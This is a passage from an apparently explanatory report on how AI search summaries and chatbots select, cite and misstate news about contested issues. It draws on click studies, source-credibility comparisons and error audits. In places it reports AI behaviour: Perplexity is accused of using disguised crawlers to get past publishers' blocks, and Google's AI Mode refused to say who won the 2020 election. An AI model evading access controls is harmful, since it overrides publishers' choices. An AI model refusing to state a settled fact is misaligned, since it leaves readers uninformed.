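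For those 54 searches, the summary may well be an improvement, since the rent-cap summary at least mentions the second study. In the 19 searches where the Overview prevented a visit, the reader missed at least one web page. In the rent-cap case, that page could have been the landlords' press release or the newspaper's report, which mentions the small builders' cooperative and the source of the study's funding.

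Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, made a similar argument in an interview with PPC Land. She said that Overviews replace clicks from people who would have skimmed a headline and left. In this view, a reader prepared to spend ten minutes on a long article will not accept an Overview instead.

Agarwal and Sen's revised paper tests the claim that the clicks Overviews prevent are shallow. If it is true, people who never saw an Overview should make more shallow visits. The researchers compared how often each group used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything on it, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful difference on any of the three.

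This counts against Reid's argument but does not refute it. The extra clicks were about 40% of the second group's clicks on these searches, so a real difference in their quality would have moved the group's average by less than half as much. Time on a page is also a rough measure of reading, since people leave tabs open. Sen acknowledged on Seufert's podcast that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension could not observe.

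### What clicks can't show about disputes

None of these studies reports separate results for news about contested issues. PPC Land's account of the revised experiment divides searches by purpose. Searches for information made up 71% of the total, and hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search in that group. But that category could include both how to boil an egg and whether a rent cap works. Sen told Seufert that with about a thousand people, the study quickly loses the ability to detect effects in smaller groups.

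The effect on disputes could be larger or smaller than average. People who already have an opinion about the cap may be satisfied with a summary that seems to confirm it. Others may distrust a short answer to a question they know is controversial, and open several articles to check it.

Click records can understate or overstate how much coverage people take in. Searching to follow up on a news story was common in Reed's survey, and some of the people who do this have presumably read or watched a report first. If they then read the Overview and click nothing, the search counts as zero-click, even though they have seen two accounts of the story. A click counts as a visit even if the reader gives up after the first paragraph.

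Click records don't show whether anyone read the summary, either. In some of the 73 zero-click searches, people may have skipped the Overview and found what they needed in a snippet, or rephrased the question and searched again. The records also omit anything people learn offline.

The experiment covered only Chrome on computers. Chapekis and colleagues point out that an Overview on a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more," which could make clicks on them even rarer. The experiment also ended in February 2026, before Google began moving more links next to the sentences they support.

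Browser and notification summaries need separate tests. A browser summary appears when the article is already open, so its test should measure how much of the article the person goes on to read, which click counts don't measure. On a lock screen, the alternative to the summary is the newsroom's own short alert.

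## Which questions get a summary and which sources it uses

Readers can stop at a summary only if the system shows them one. Whether it shows a summary and which pages it uses can both produce a selection effect, meaning that the sources or claims readers see differ systematically from those that were available.

### How often an Overview appears

Estimates range from 8% of searches to 94%, mainly because researchers tested very different kinds of searches.

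*The Rise of AI Search*, by Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo of MIT, covers the most countries. They took 11,372 English queries from existing collections, mostly questions people had typed into a search engine or posted on Quora. They ran the queries in seven countries in the autumn of 2024, repeated them there in August and September 2025, and then added 236 more countries and territories. The paper's headline figure of 24,000 queries counts both years. Repeating the queries let them separate changes at Google from changes in how people search.

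Xu and colleagues instead ran 55,393 trending searches, which Google lists as popular or rapidly rising, over 40 days in the spring of 2026. Riley Grossman and colleagues tested both kinds of search for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, focused on politics. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes her analysis of more than 17,000 results pages.

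| Study | Date and place | Searches | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Search* | Autumn 2024, U.S. | Stored queries, mostly questions | 42% |
| *The Rise of AI Search* | August–September 2025, U.S. | The same queries | 67% |
| ADM+S Centre | April–June 2025, Australia | Politics and political news | Nearly half |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | December 2025, U.S. | 5,000 typical searches by real users | 51.5% |
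| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | December 2025, U.S. | Trending searches | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026, U.S. | Trending searches | 13.7% |

Only about 8% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran were questions. Questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. About two-thirds of the queries in the MIT list were questions. With that proportion, the trending searches would have produced an Overview about 46% of the time instead of 13.7%. Half of the trending searches were also about sports, and people who search for a team often just want the score.

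Phrasing a search as a question only modestly raises the chance of an Overview by itself. When Grossman and colleagues cut 1,000 questions down to keywords, such as changing "when was the first cell phone call made" to "first cell phone call," the share with an Overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. The gap between questions and other searches is much larger among trending searches, probably because people tend to write a question when they want an explanation and a name when they want a website or the latest news.

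Overviews also appeared less often for newer topics, on 4.8% of searches that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% of those that had been trending longer. Location can matter more than either factor. In late 2025, Overviews appeared on 55% to 70% of the MIT queries in most countries that had them, but on 7.4% in Iceland and none in France.

No single rate therefore describes contested issues. The invented search "did the rent cap reduce homebuilding" is closest to the group of 211 trending searches that began with "did," and 39.8% of those produced an Overview. The rate for searches beginning with "why" was 73.4%.

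### The change in Covid searches

*The Rise of AI Search* found the biggest change among Covid queries, 1% of which produced an Overview in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only 74 queries on the list mentioned Covid, but a jump that large is very unlikely to be chance. The general expansion of Overviews does not explain it, since the rate for other health queries in the same countries rose only from 51% to about 72%. Google almost certainly held back Overviews on Covid in 2024 and had stopped by late summer 2025.

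Aral and colleagues infer that American politics caused the change. The Biden administration had pressed platforms to curb Covid misinformation, and Donald Trump signed an executive order condemning that policy on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. They write that the Covid rate then jumped "almost overnight." The data cannot show how quickly it rose, because the two rounds of searches were about ten months apart. Google could have made the change at any time in between, including before Trump took office.

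A less political possibility is that a newer model met Google's quality standard for showing Overviews on the subject and the old one did not. The paper cites no statement from Google about the change, but it does show that a company can start or stop showing AI answers on a whole subject without telling the public. It also reports that only half of the Covid Overviews in 2025 displayed any references, compared with 92% of Overviews on other subjects.

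### Politics and elections

Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 7.5% of trending political searches, about half the overall rate. They take this as a sign of Google's stated caution on sensitive topics, but 26.6% of health searches, which are also sensitive, produced one. The low rate for political searches may partly reflect what people type when a politician is in the news. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for, 93.8% of the searches produced an Overview.

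Weinbrand found that searches about political issues produced longer, more elaborate Overviews, often without prominent links beside the text, while searches about political news and procedure tended to produce shorter ones. She suggests that Google may deliberately treat unfolding events more cautiously than long-running topics, which would fit the low rates for trending searches.

This matters for premise 1, the claim that many people encounter contested issues through AI summaries. If Google is cautious mainly about the day's news, that caution does not apply to most long-running disputes. A resident who searches for last night's council vote on the rent cap may get only links, while someone who asks a month later whether rent caps reduce building has a good chance of getting an Overview. Grossman and colleagues also report that debate questions such as "Should LGBT rights be protected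 by law?" frequently get Overviews.

Some political searches in the Australian data produced only a notice that an Overview was not available. This notice was most common for political figures and sensitive topics. It gives no reason, so a reader can't tell whether Google found too few reliable pages, had a technical problem or chose not to answer. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, found a similar problem when it tested Google searches about three German state elections in September 2026. Its main finding was that Google's use of AI results was opaque and hard to make sense of (Reuter, 2026, *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*).

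A refusal can also make a settled fact look disputed. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that one week before the 2026 midterms, AI Mode declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 election. Journalists in other countries got the correct answer from AI Mode, as did people who asked Google's separate Gemini app. Google called the refusal a technical gap, but Molloy objects that nobody outside the company can check this explanation.

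Most of the measurements above may already understate how often people get an AI answer. Google said in May 2026 that some searches would open an interactive AI interface instead of the usual list of links, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026). AI Mode can now also draw on a user's Gmail, according to Silva's *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (2026). Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser with no history for each search, so their method cannot capture answers tailored to someone's private data.

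### Whether the cited sources are more credible

The two largest studies disagree about the quality of the pages that Overviews cite. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite.

The MIT researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates media outlets for accuracy and political leaning. It rated only 18.7% of the domains cited in Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. The researchers also merged its "medium" and "low" credibility groups into one. An outlet with an uneven record therefore counted the same as a site promoting conspiracy theories, and a shift from very good sources to mediocre ones would have appeared as a rise in low-credibility sources.

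Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 by combining several sets of expert and public ratings into the one number that best captures what the ratings have in common. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Scores were available for 60.5% of the links in Overviews and 51.8% of those on the first page of ordinary results. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for first-page sites.

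Social media explains part of this gap. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 41.4% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the links in Overviews. Citing fewer Facebook posts raises an Overview's average even if its news sites are no better than those on the rest of the page. Because Media Bias/Fact Check rates media outlets, social platforms probably dropped out of the MIT comparison. The two findings could then both be correct if Overviews cite fewer social media posts but draw on slightly weaker outlets among the rest.

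The studies also differ in date and in the searches they used, so Google may have improved its selection of sources between them. A third comparison suggests that Overviews and ordinary results differ little in the credibility of the rated media outlets they cite. For the questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for about half of the sources. Medium- or low-credibility outlets made up 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews and 10.6% in ordinary results. Ratings of media outlets may not capture a larger difference in the use of official records. Overviews cited Congress's own website less often than ordinary results did, by 47 percentage points, and cited the *New York Times*, Politico and the Associated Press more often.

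In the most recent data, Overviews cite higher-rated sites than the first page of search results does, including for politics, where cited sites averaged 0.737 against 0.670 for the first page. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that Overviews rely on poor sources. The MIT team also reports that Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones, but that finding depends on the same ratings, which cover about a fifth of the domains.

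### Sources from beyond the first page

Google describes Overviews as backed by top web results. Xu and colleagues compared each Overview with the ordinary results on the same page and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear in those results. Only a quarter of the cited domains were among the top five.

These additional sources averaged higher on the credibility score (0.758) than cited sources that also appeared on the first page (0.724), and only 3.4% of them were social media. One likely reason for the mismatch is query fan-out, since the extra searches can find pages that rank too low to reach the first page for the user's original query.

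The overlap is even smaller for individual pages than for whole sites. Grossman and colleagues pooled the pages from the Overview and the ordinary results for each query and found that, on average, only 18% appeared in both. For debate questions, 24% did. A reader who scrolls past the Overview to check it will therefore see mostly different pages from its sources.

Small changes to a search can also change the sources. The same researchers made edits that didn't affect the meaning, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark, and compared the source lists before and after on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). Overviews scored 0.49 and ordinary results 0.74. Some of that variation would have occurred without the edits, since running an identical search twice scored 0.69 for Overviews and 0.86 for ordinary results.

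### How the choice of study can settle the answer

A credibility score applies to a website, so it does not reveal whether the chosen pages represent both sides of a dispute. Suppose that in the rent-cap case the software retrieves only pages about the study that found a fall in permits. A careful model could write:

> Possibly. Building permits for large buildings fell 12% after the city capped rents, and researchers say the cap may be to blame.

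If the software retrieves only the study that found no change, an equally careful model could write:

> Probably not. Researchers found no change in homebuilding after the city capped rents.

Each summary's sources support its claims, and the first summary even keeps the word "may." Yet the two residents would come away with opposite impressions. A better writing model could not fix this, because the necessary text is missing.

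Most Overviews could cite both studies, since the median Overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited eight pages. But those eight pages could all draw on one study if the landlords' association issues a press release that local websites rewrite. The other study might exist only as a university report titled "Residential permitting under price regulation," which shares few words with the resident's search. An ordinary search engine could rank that report just as low, but its list of links would at least show the landlords' name beside their press release.

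Grossman and colleagues recorded a case in which a single source determined the answer. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won. The Overview listed Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The other pages had no result to contradict it because the match had not yet taken place.

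### Which newsrooms get named

A newsroom can supply the facts in an AI answer without the reader learning the newsroom's name. Bridgman and Owen tested this at McGill University in February 2026 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (*AI News Audit*, 2026).

The first test used questions about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, so the models had to rely on their training. For stories from before the end of each model's training, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source. The 92% figure does not apply to answers produced with web search. Without search, a model has no list of pages to cite, and it may have learned about the same event from newspapers, agency reports and Wikipedia.

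In a second test, closer to what readers see, the researchers turned web search on and asked about 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets. A typical question was "What's happening with suburban malls and condo development in the Greater Toronto Area?" Of the responses, 52% included at least one link to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, between 1% and 16% of responses named the outlet that had published the article.

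When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named the outlet in 74% to 97% of responses. Bridgman and Owen conclude that the models' usual failure to name outlets is a design choice. But these figures overstate how easily a company could change that, because a model could simply repeat the name from the question.

The audit used cheaper versions of the models and did not include AI Overviews, which display their links more prominently. Still, it shows why naming a source in the text warns readers better than linking to it. Readers immediately see the phrase "according to a study funded by landlords", but they may not look at a small link to the landlords' website.

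### Paywalls, blocks and licensing deals

Publishers also influence selection, because they can restrict access to their pages. However, paywalls seem to offer only limited protection against losing credit for a story. In the Canadian test, responses covered at least some of an article's distinctive reporting for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. The models usually found the same story elsewhere, although they sometimes cited paywalled pages directly. In a small check of the ordinary chatbot websites, Claude reported facts about a canceled condo project that had appeared in the paywalled *Toronto Star*, but credited *Toronto Life*, which was free.

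A publisher can block an AI company's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Publishers usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers a site does not want. Compliance is largely voluntary. The BBC uses such blocks, and the way four AI systems treat it illustrates the consequences.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to the four systems and analyzed more than 2,500 links (*Revealed*, 2026). The test ran in October and November 2025, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026), which also explains what control publishers had at the time.

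| System | The BBC's control over its pages | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Could block them, and did | None |
| Gemini | Could block them without affecting its place in Google Search | None |
| Perplexity | Blocked the crawlers, but its pages still appeared | 36% |
| AI Overviews | Could not withdraw without losing visibility in Google Search | 52.5% |

The BBC's absence from ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks of its journalism. An OpenAI spokesperson said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that the company respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News to keep their content out of ChatGPT's responses. Perplexity's case is less clear. Tobitt reports that the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also buys material from other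 companies' crawlers, and says it has changed its contracts with those companies.

Grossman and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared repeatedly in both ordinary results and Overviews, including the *New York Times*, CNN, the BBC and Reuters. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site's content.

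Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect AI Overviews, yet Overviews cited sites with the block less often than ordinary search did. The researchers adjusted for each site's popularity and subject matter, but sites that block AI may differ in other ways, such as having a paywall, so this association does not establish that Google penalizes them.

Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher for its content, plausibly influence which sources a summary uses, but the evidence is weaker. The *Guardian* has such a deal with OpenAI and appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers in the IPPR test, compared with 4% for the *Telegraph*, 1% for the *Sun* and none for the *Daily Mail*. But the *Guardian* was also the most cited outlet on Gemini, appearing in 53% of answers, which its deal with OpenAI can't explain. The absence of the BBC, Britain's most popular news source, from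 both systems probably helped the *Guardian*.

To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would have to compare the same outlet on the same questions before and after it signed. IPPR calls its test small-scale. An AI model generated the queries, which covered celebrity news and sport as well as politics, and only 61 produced an Overview. But IPPR's concern about local newspapers does not depend on these percentages. If AI companies do favor outlets they pay, small publishers will be at a disadvantage because they are less likely to be offered a deal.

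The newspaper in the rent-cap case has good reason to block AI crawlers, since it paid for the reporting and wants people to subscribe. The landlords' association wants its press release to reach as many people as possible, so it blocks nothing. If both follow their own interests, a chatbot may find the study that blames the cap but not the newspaper's account of who funded it. This can happen even if the chatbot's operator doesn't favor the landlords, although the operator could offer to pay the newspaper for access.

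## Factual errors in AI summaries of news

An AI summary can be wrong because the model misstates the contents of the pages it used, even when the software retrieved the right ones, or because it accurately repeats a page that is wrong. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" to distinguish these problems. A summary is faithful to the degree that its source supports its statements, whether or not the source is correct.

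In the invented rent-cap report, building permits fell 12%. A summary that gave the fall as 21% would be unfaithful. If the reporter had misread the study and permits had fallen only 2%, a summary that gave 12% would be faithful but false. If the model instead gave 2%, having learned the correct figure from another text, its summary would be true but unfaithful.

A summary's faithfulness to its source is easier to test than its truth, because anyone with both texts can compare them. Testing truth requires someone who knows the subject or a set of questions with known answers.

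### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, Apple's new notification summaries generated a false headline that Luigi Mangione had shot himself and displayed it to some iPhone users under BBC News's name. Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive in a Pennsylvania prison. According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024), the BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged the company to disable the feature.

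Other errors soon came to light. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes one alert that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship final he had not yet played, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes a case closer to a political dispute. The *New York Times* sent a headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the phone shortened it to "Netanyahu arrested."

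Apple suspended its AI notification summaries for news apps in January 2025. It restored them that July in a test version of iOS 26, with a warning in red that summarizing may change a headline's meaning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*.

The false alerts show that the errors happened but not how often. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), Apple's model summarized 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, and in 15% of them it added an association that the text did not contain. Real news alerts are usually less ambiguous, so the rate for them is probably lower.

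### What journalists found in chatbot answers

In December 2024 the BBC also put 100 news questions to the chatbots ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who rated the answers found a significant problem in 51% of them and at least some problem in 91%, according to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025). Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) adds that 19% of the answers citing the BBC introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

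The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, followed with a larger round, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of the same four chatbots between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip up the chatbots. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks for the test.

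In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and another 353 answers to questions about local news, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. On each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked the evidence for every rating of "significant issues".

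| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing: the cited source supports the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context: a non-expert could understand the answer | 14% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6% |
| Adding opinions that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% of answers using its content |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, not just false ones. Sourcing problems, which include giving no link at all, were the most common kind, and Gemini accounted for a large part of them. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the 45% would have been about 34%. But Gemini had the lowest rate of significant problems with factual accuracy, excluding quotations, at 14%, compared with 16% to 20% for the others.

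The test itself may have caused some of Gemini's attribution errors. More than half of its answers contained phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the test's instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. Without that instruction, the same question might produce fewer false attributions.

Answers to contested questions had significant issues more often than answers to straightforward ones. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 40% of those about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, compared with 9% of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. Part of this gap comes from the rating criteria, because a question about the World Cup offers few chances to confuse opinion with fact. The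 rate was 47% for answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was hard to answer mainly because the toll kept changing.

The ratings also depend on who made them. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences between languages, between websites, and in how strictly the journalists rated could each explain some of that range. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Nobody rated human-written summaries on the same scale, so the study can't show whether a hurried human editor would have done better.

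### Whether the chatbots improved

Among the AI answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a smaller change that could be due to chance given the number of answers.

Two differences between the rounds complicate the comparison. The organizers had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for chatbots. That would exaggerate the improvement. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which could make the improvement look smaller than it was.

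When the EBU (2025) released the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October 2025 study seems to be the latest round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the study's figures alongside an appeal for new rules. Those figures describe systems that companies have since replaced. The study tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5 by the time the study appeared.

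### Questions about the same day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models and scored them against known answers instead of having journalists rate them. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The 2,100 questions covered details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Suzgun and the study's senior researcher, James Zou, call the leading scores a meaningful improvement over earlier tests of this kind.

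The ranking partly reflects the BBC's blocks on AI companies, because a company that respects those blocks is at a disadvantage in this test. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did.

Giving the chatbots answers to choose from also helped them. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them, and the lower figure is closer to what someone typing a question would experience.

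Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots understood Hindi well enough but often answered from English pages. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a chatbot answered 10%, using an English shipping site that gave 10% to 12%. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

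The answer about Indian sailors matched the page the chatbot had found, so a company that checked only answers against their cited pages would have missed the error. Such "smart wrong" answers, as the researchers call them, made up 32.7% of the 1,497 errors. Another 38.8% occurred because the search found nothing relevant enough, and only 3.3% came from misreading the right article. Three language models classified the errors and all agreed on only 54.5% of them, so these shares are approximate, but search was clearly the main weak point.

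### Questions that contain a mistake

People also ask questions that assume something false. Suzgun and colleagues tested how AI systems handle them by changing one detail in questions about American and Canadian news. A BBC article had cited the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate. The right answer was "insufficient information," but 53% was among the options.

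The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at spotting it, accepted it 20% of the time.

These scores may make the models look worse than they would to a reader. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but picked the right option only 46% of the time. Someone who read its whole reply would often have seen a warning that didn't count toward its score.

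Chatbots caught falsehoods more easily when governments had spread them on purpose. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. In mid-July 2026 they took 15 false stories promoted by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise.

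A response counted as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analyzed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on search pages did so less often, but still more than half the time. Google's Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries debunked fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

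The test also compared AI responses with ordinary search results, which most of the others did not do. NPR counted how often an AI response never challenged the false story, and how often the only relevant links on the first page of results repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the links, and search summaries failed more often. The standard for links was generous, because a results page passed if it had one sound article among several false ones, even though a reader might open a false one. This strengthens the result for chatbots, but it also means that search summaries could have failed more often than the links and still left some readers no worse off.

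Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses offered useful context. A failure rate on propaganda is indeed weak evidence about everyday searches, and the sample was small, with 27 Overviews and fewer than 15 Bing summaries. The companies can still act on such findings. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had gone wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

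The two tests may have come out so differently partly because fact-checkers write about well-known propaganda, and a chatbot can find their articles. No fact-checker had written about the details that Suzgun and colleagues altered. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Accuracy varies by language for the same reason. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. A false rumor about a city's rent cap would probably be harder to catch than those falsehoods in either language, because only one local newspaper might check it.

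### Why the error rates seem to conflict

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on various subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed only for bias or poor sources, on which reasonable graders can disagree.

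A 90% failure rate on elections and a 95.6% success rate on same-day news could both be correct, because the tests counted different things.

| Test | What it counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Answers with a significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Answers with a significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions the best chatbot got wrong | 4.4% |
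| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | Open questions six chatbots got wrong | 29–30% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Chatbot answers that did not fully debunk a false story | About 25% |

Other studies check individual sentences or claims instead of whole answers. Xia and colleagues found that the articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in browser summaries, and Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages. These rates look better than the rates for whole answers because a long answer contains many claims that could be wrong.

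Suppose that 2.5% of the sentences in a set of summaries contradict their source. If errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contains no contradiction is 0.975^10, or about 78%. The summary therefore has about a 22% chance of containing at least one. For a three-sentence summary, the chance of at least one is about 7%.

Errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people in the first sentence may go on confusing them, which concentrates the contradictions in fewer summaries. If 2.5% of sentences contain a contradiction, the share of ten-sentence summaries containing at least one could range from 2.5% (every sentence in a faulty summary is wrong) to 25% (each faulty summary has exactly one wrong sentence). A study that reports only the sentence-level rate therefore doesn't show how many readers saw an error.

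The EBU and BBC found faults in 45% of answers when they excluded minor issues and in 81% when they included them. A claim that the cited page doesn't support may still be true. NPR notes that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims in Overviews were fabricated.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Refusing is a different kind of failure from repeating a falsehood, because it leaves the reader uninformed rather than misinformed.

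### Errors that matter most in a dispute

An error in an AI news summary is more serious for someone trying to follow a contested issue if it changes who holds which position, what the current situation is, or whether the disputed event happened. An error such as a wrong birthplace for Elon Musk would do little harm to anyone's understanding of politics.

The EBU and BBC found many cases in which AI assistants misattributed positions. Gemini described the Swedish broadcaster SVT as one of Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported other people's criticism. Copilot gave the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had rejected it. ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss report it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticize Hungary. In an answer about a strike by garbage collectors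 in Birmingham, England, Perplexity attributed to the city council a statement that the journalists checking the answer could not find anywhere. It also reworded a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" but kept the quotation marks.

Such errors are hard to notice because the sentence usually sounds like something the person or group might have said. In the rent-cap case, a summary might state that the tenants' union opposes any exemption for small buildings. The union took no such position in the newspaper's report, but a reader who knows it supports the cap would have no reason to doubt the claim.

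Outdated facts in AI summaries often match a real source. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, relying on a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative election, it gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again a month before the question was asked. Another Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. In a policy dispute, an old page may describe a law that has since changed. If a city exempted small buildings from its rent cap, a summary of an earlier article could leave residents arguing about the old rule.

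Readers are unlikely to catch these mistakes. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they rarely signaled doubt by declining to answer. Warnings can also appear too late in an answer to help. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot credited the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the story.

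Errors that come from accepting a false premise differ from the other two kinds because their direction depends on who is asking. Premise 3 of the gatekeeping argument requires that summaries differ systematically from reporting. Outdated facts consistently lean toward how things used to be, and errors drawn from propaganda favor the government that spread it. But a landlord who asks why the cap destroyed homebuilding and a tenant who asks why landlords faked the permit figures could each get an answer that accepts the question's assumption, and the two errors would roughly cancel out in a citywide average.

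## Lost qualifications and missing viewpoints

An AI summary can mislead readers about a dispute without containing a false sentence. It may state a tentative finding firmly, or describe two camps when there are three. These omissions are harder to count than factual errors because someone who checks each sentence against the source will find support for it.

### Measuring what a true summary leaves out

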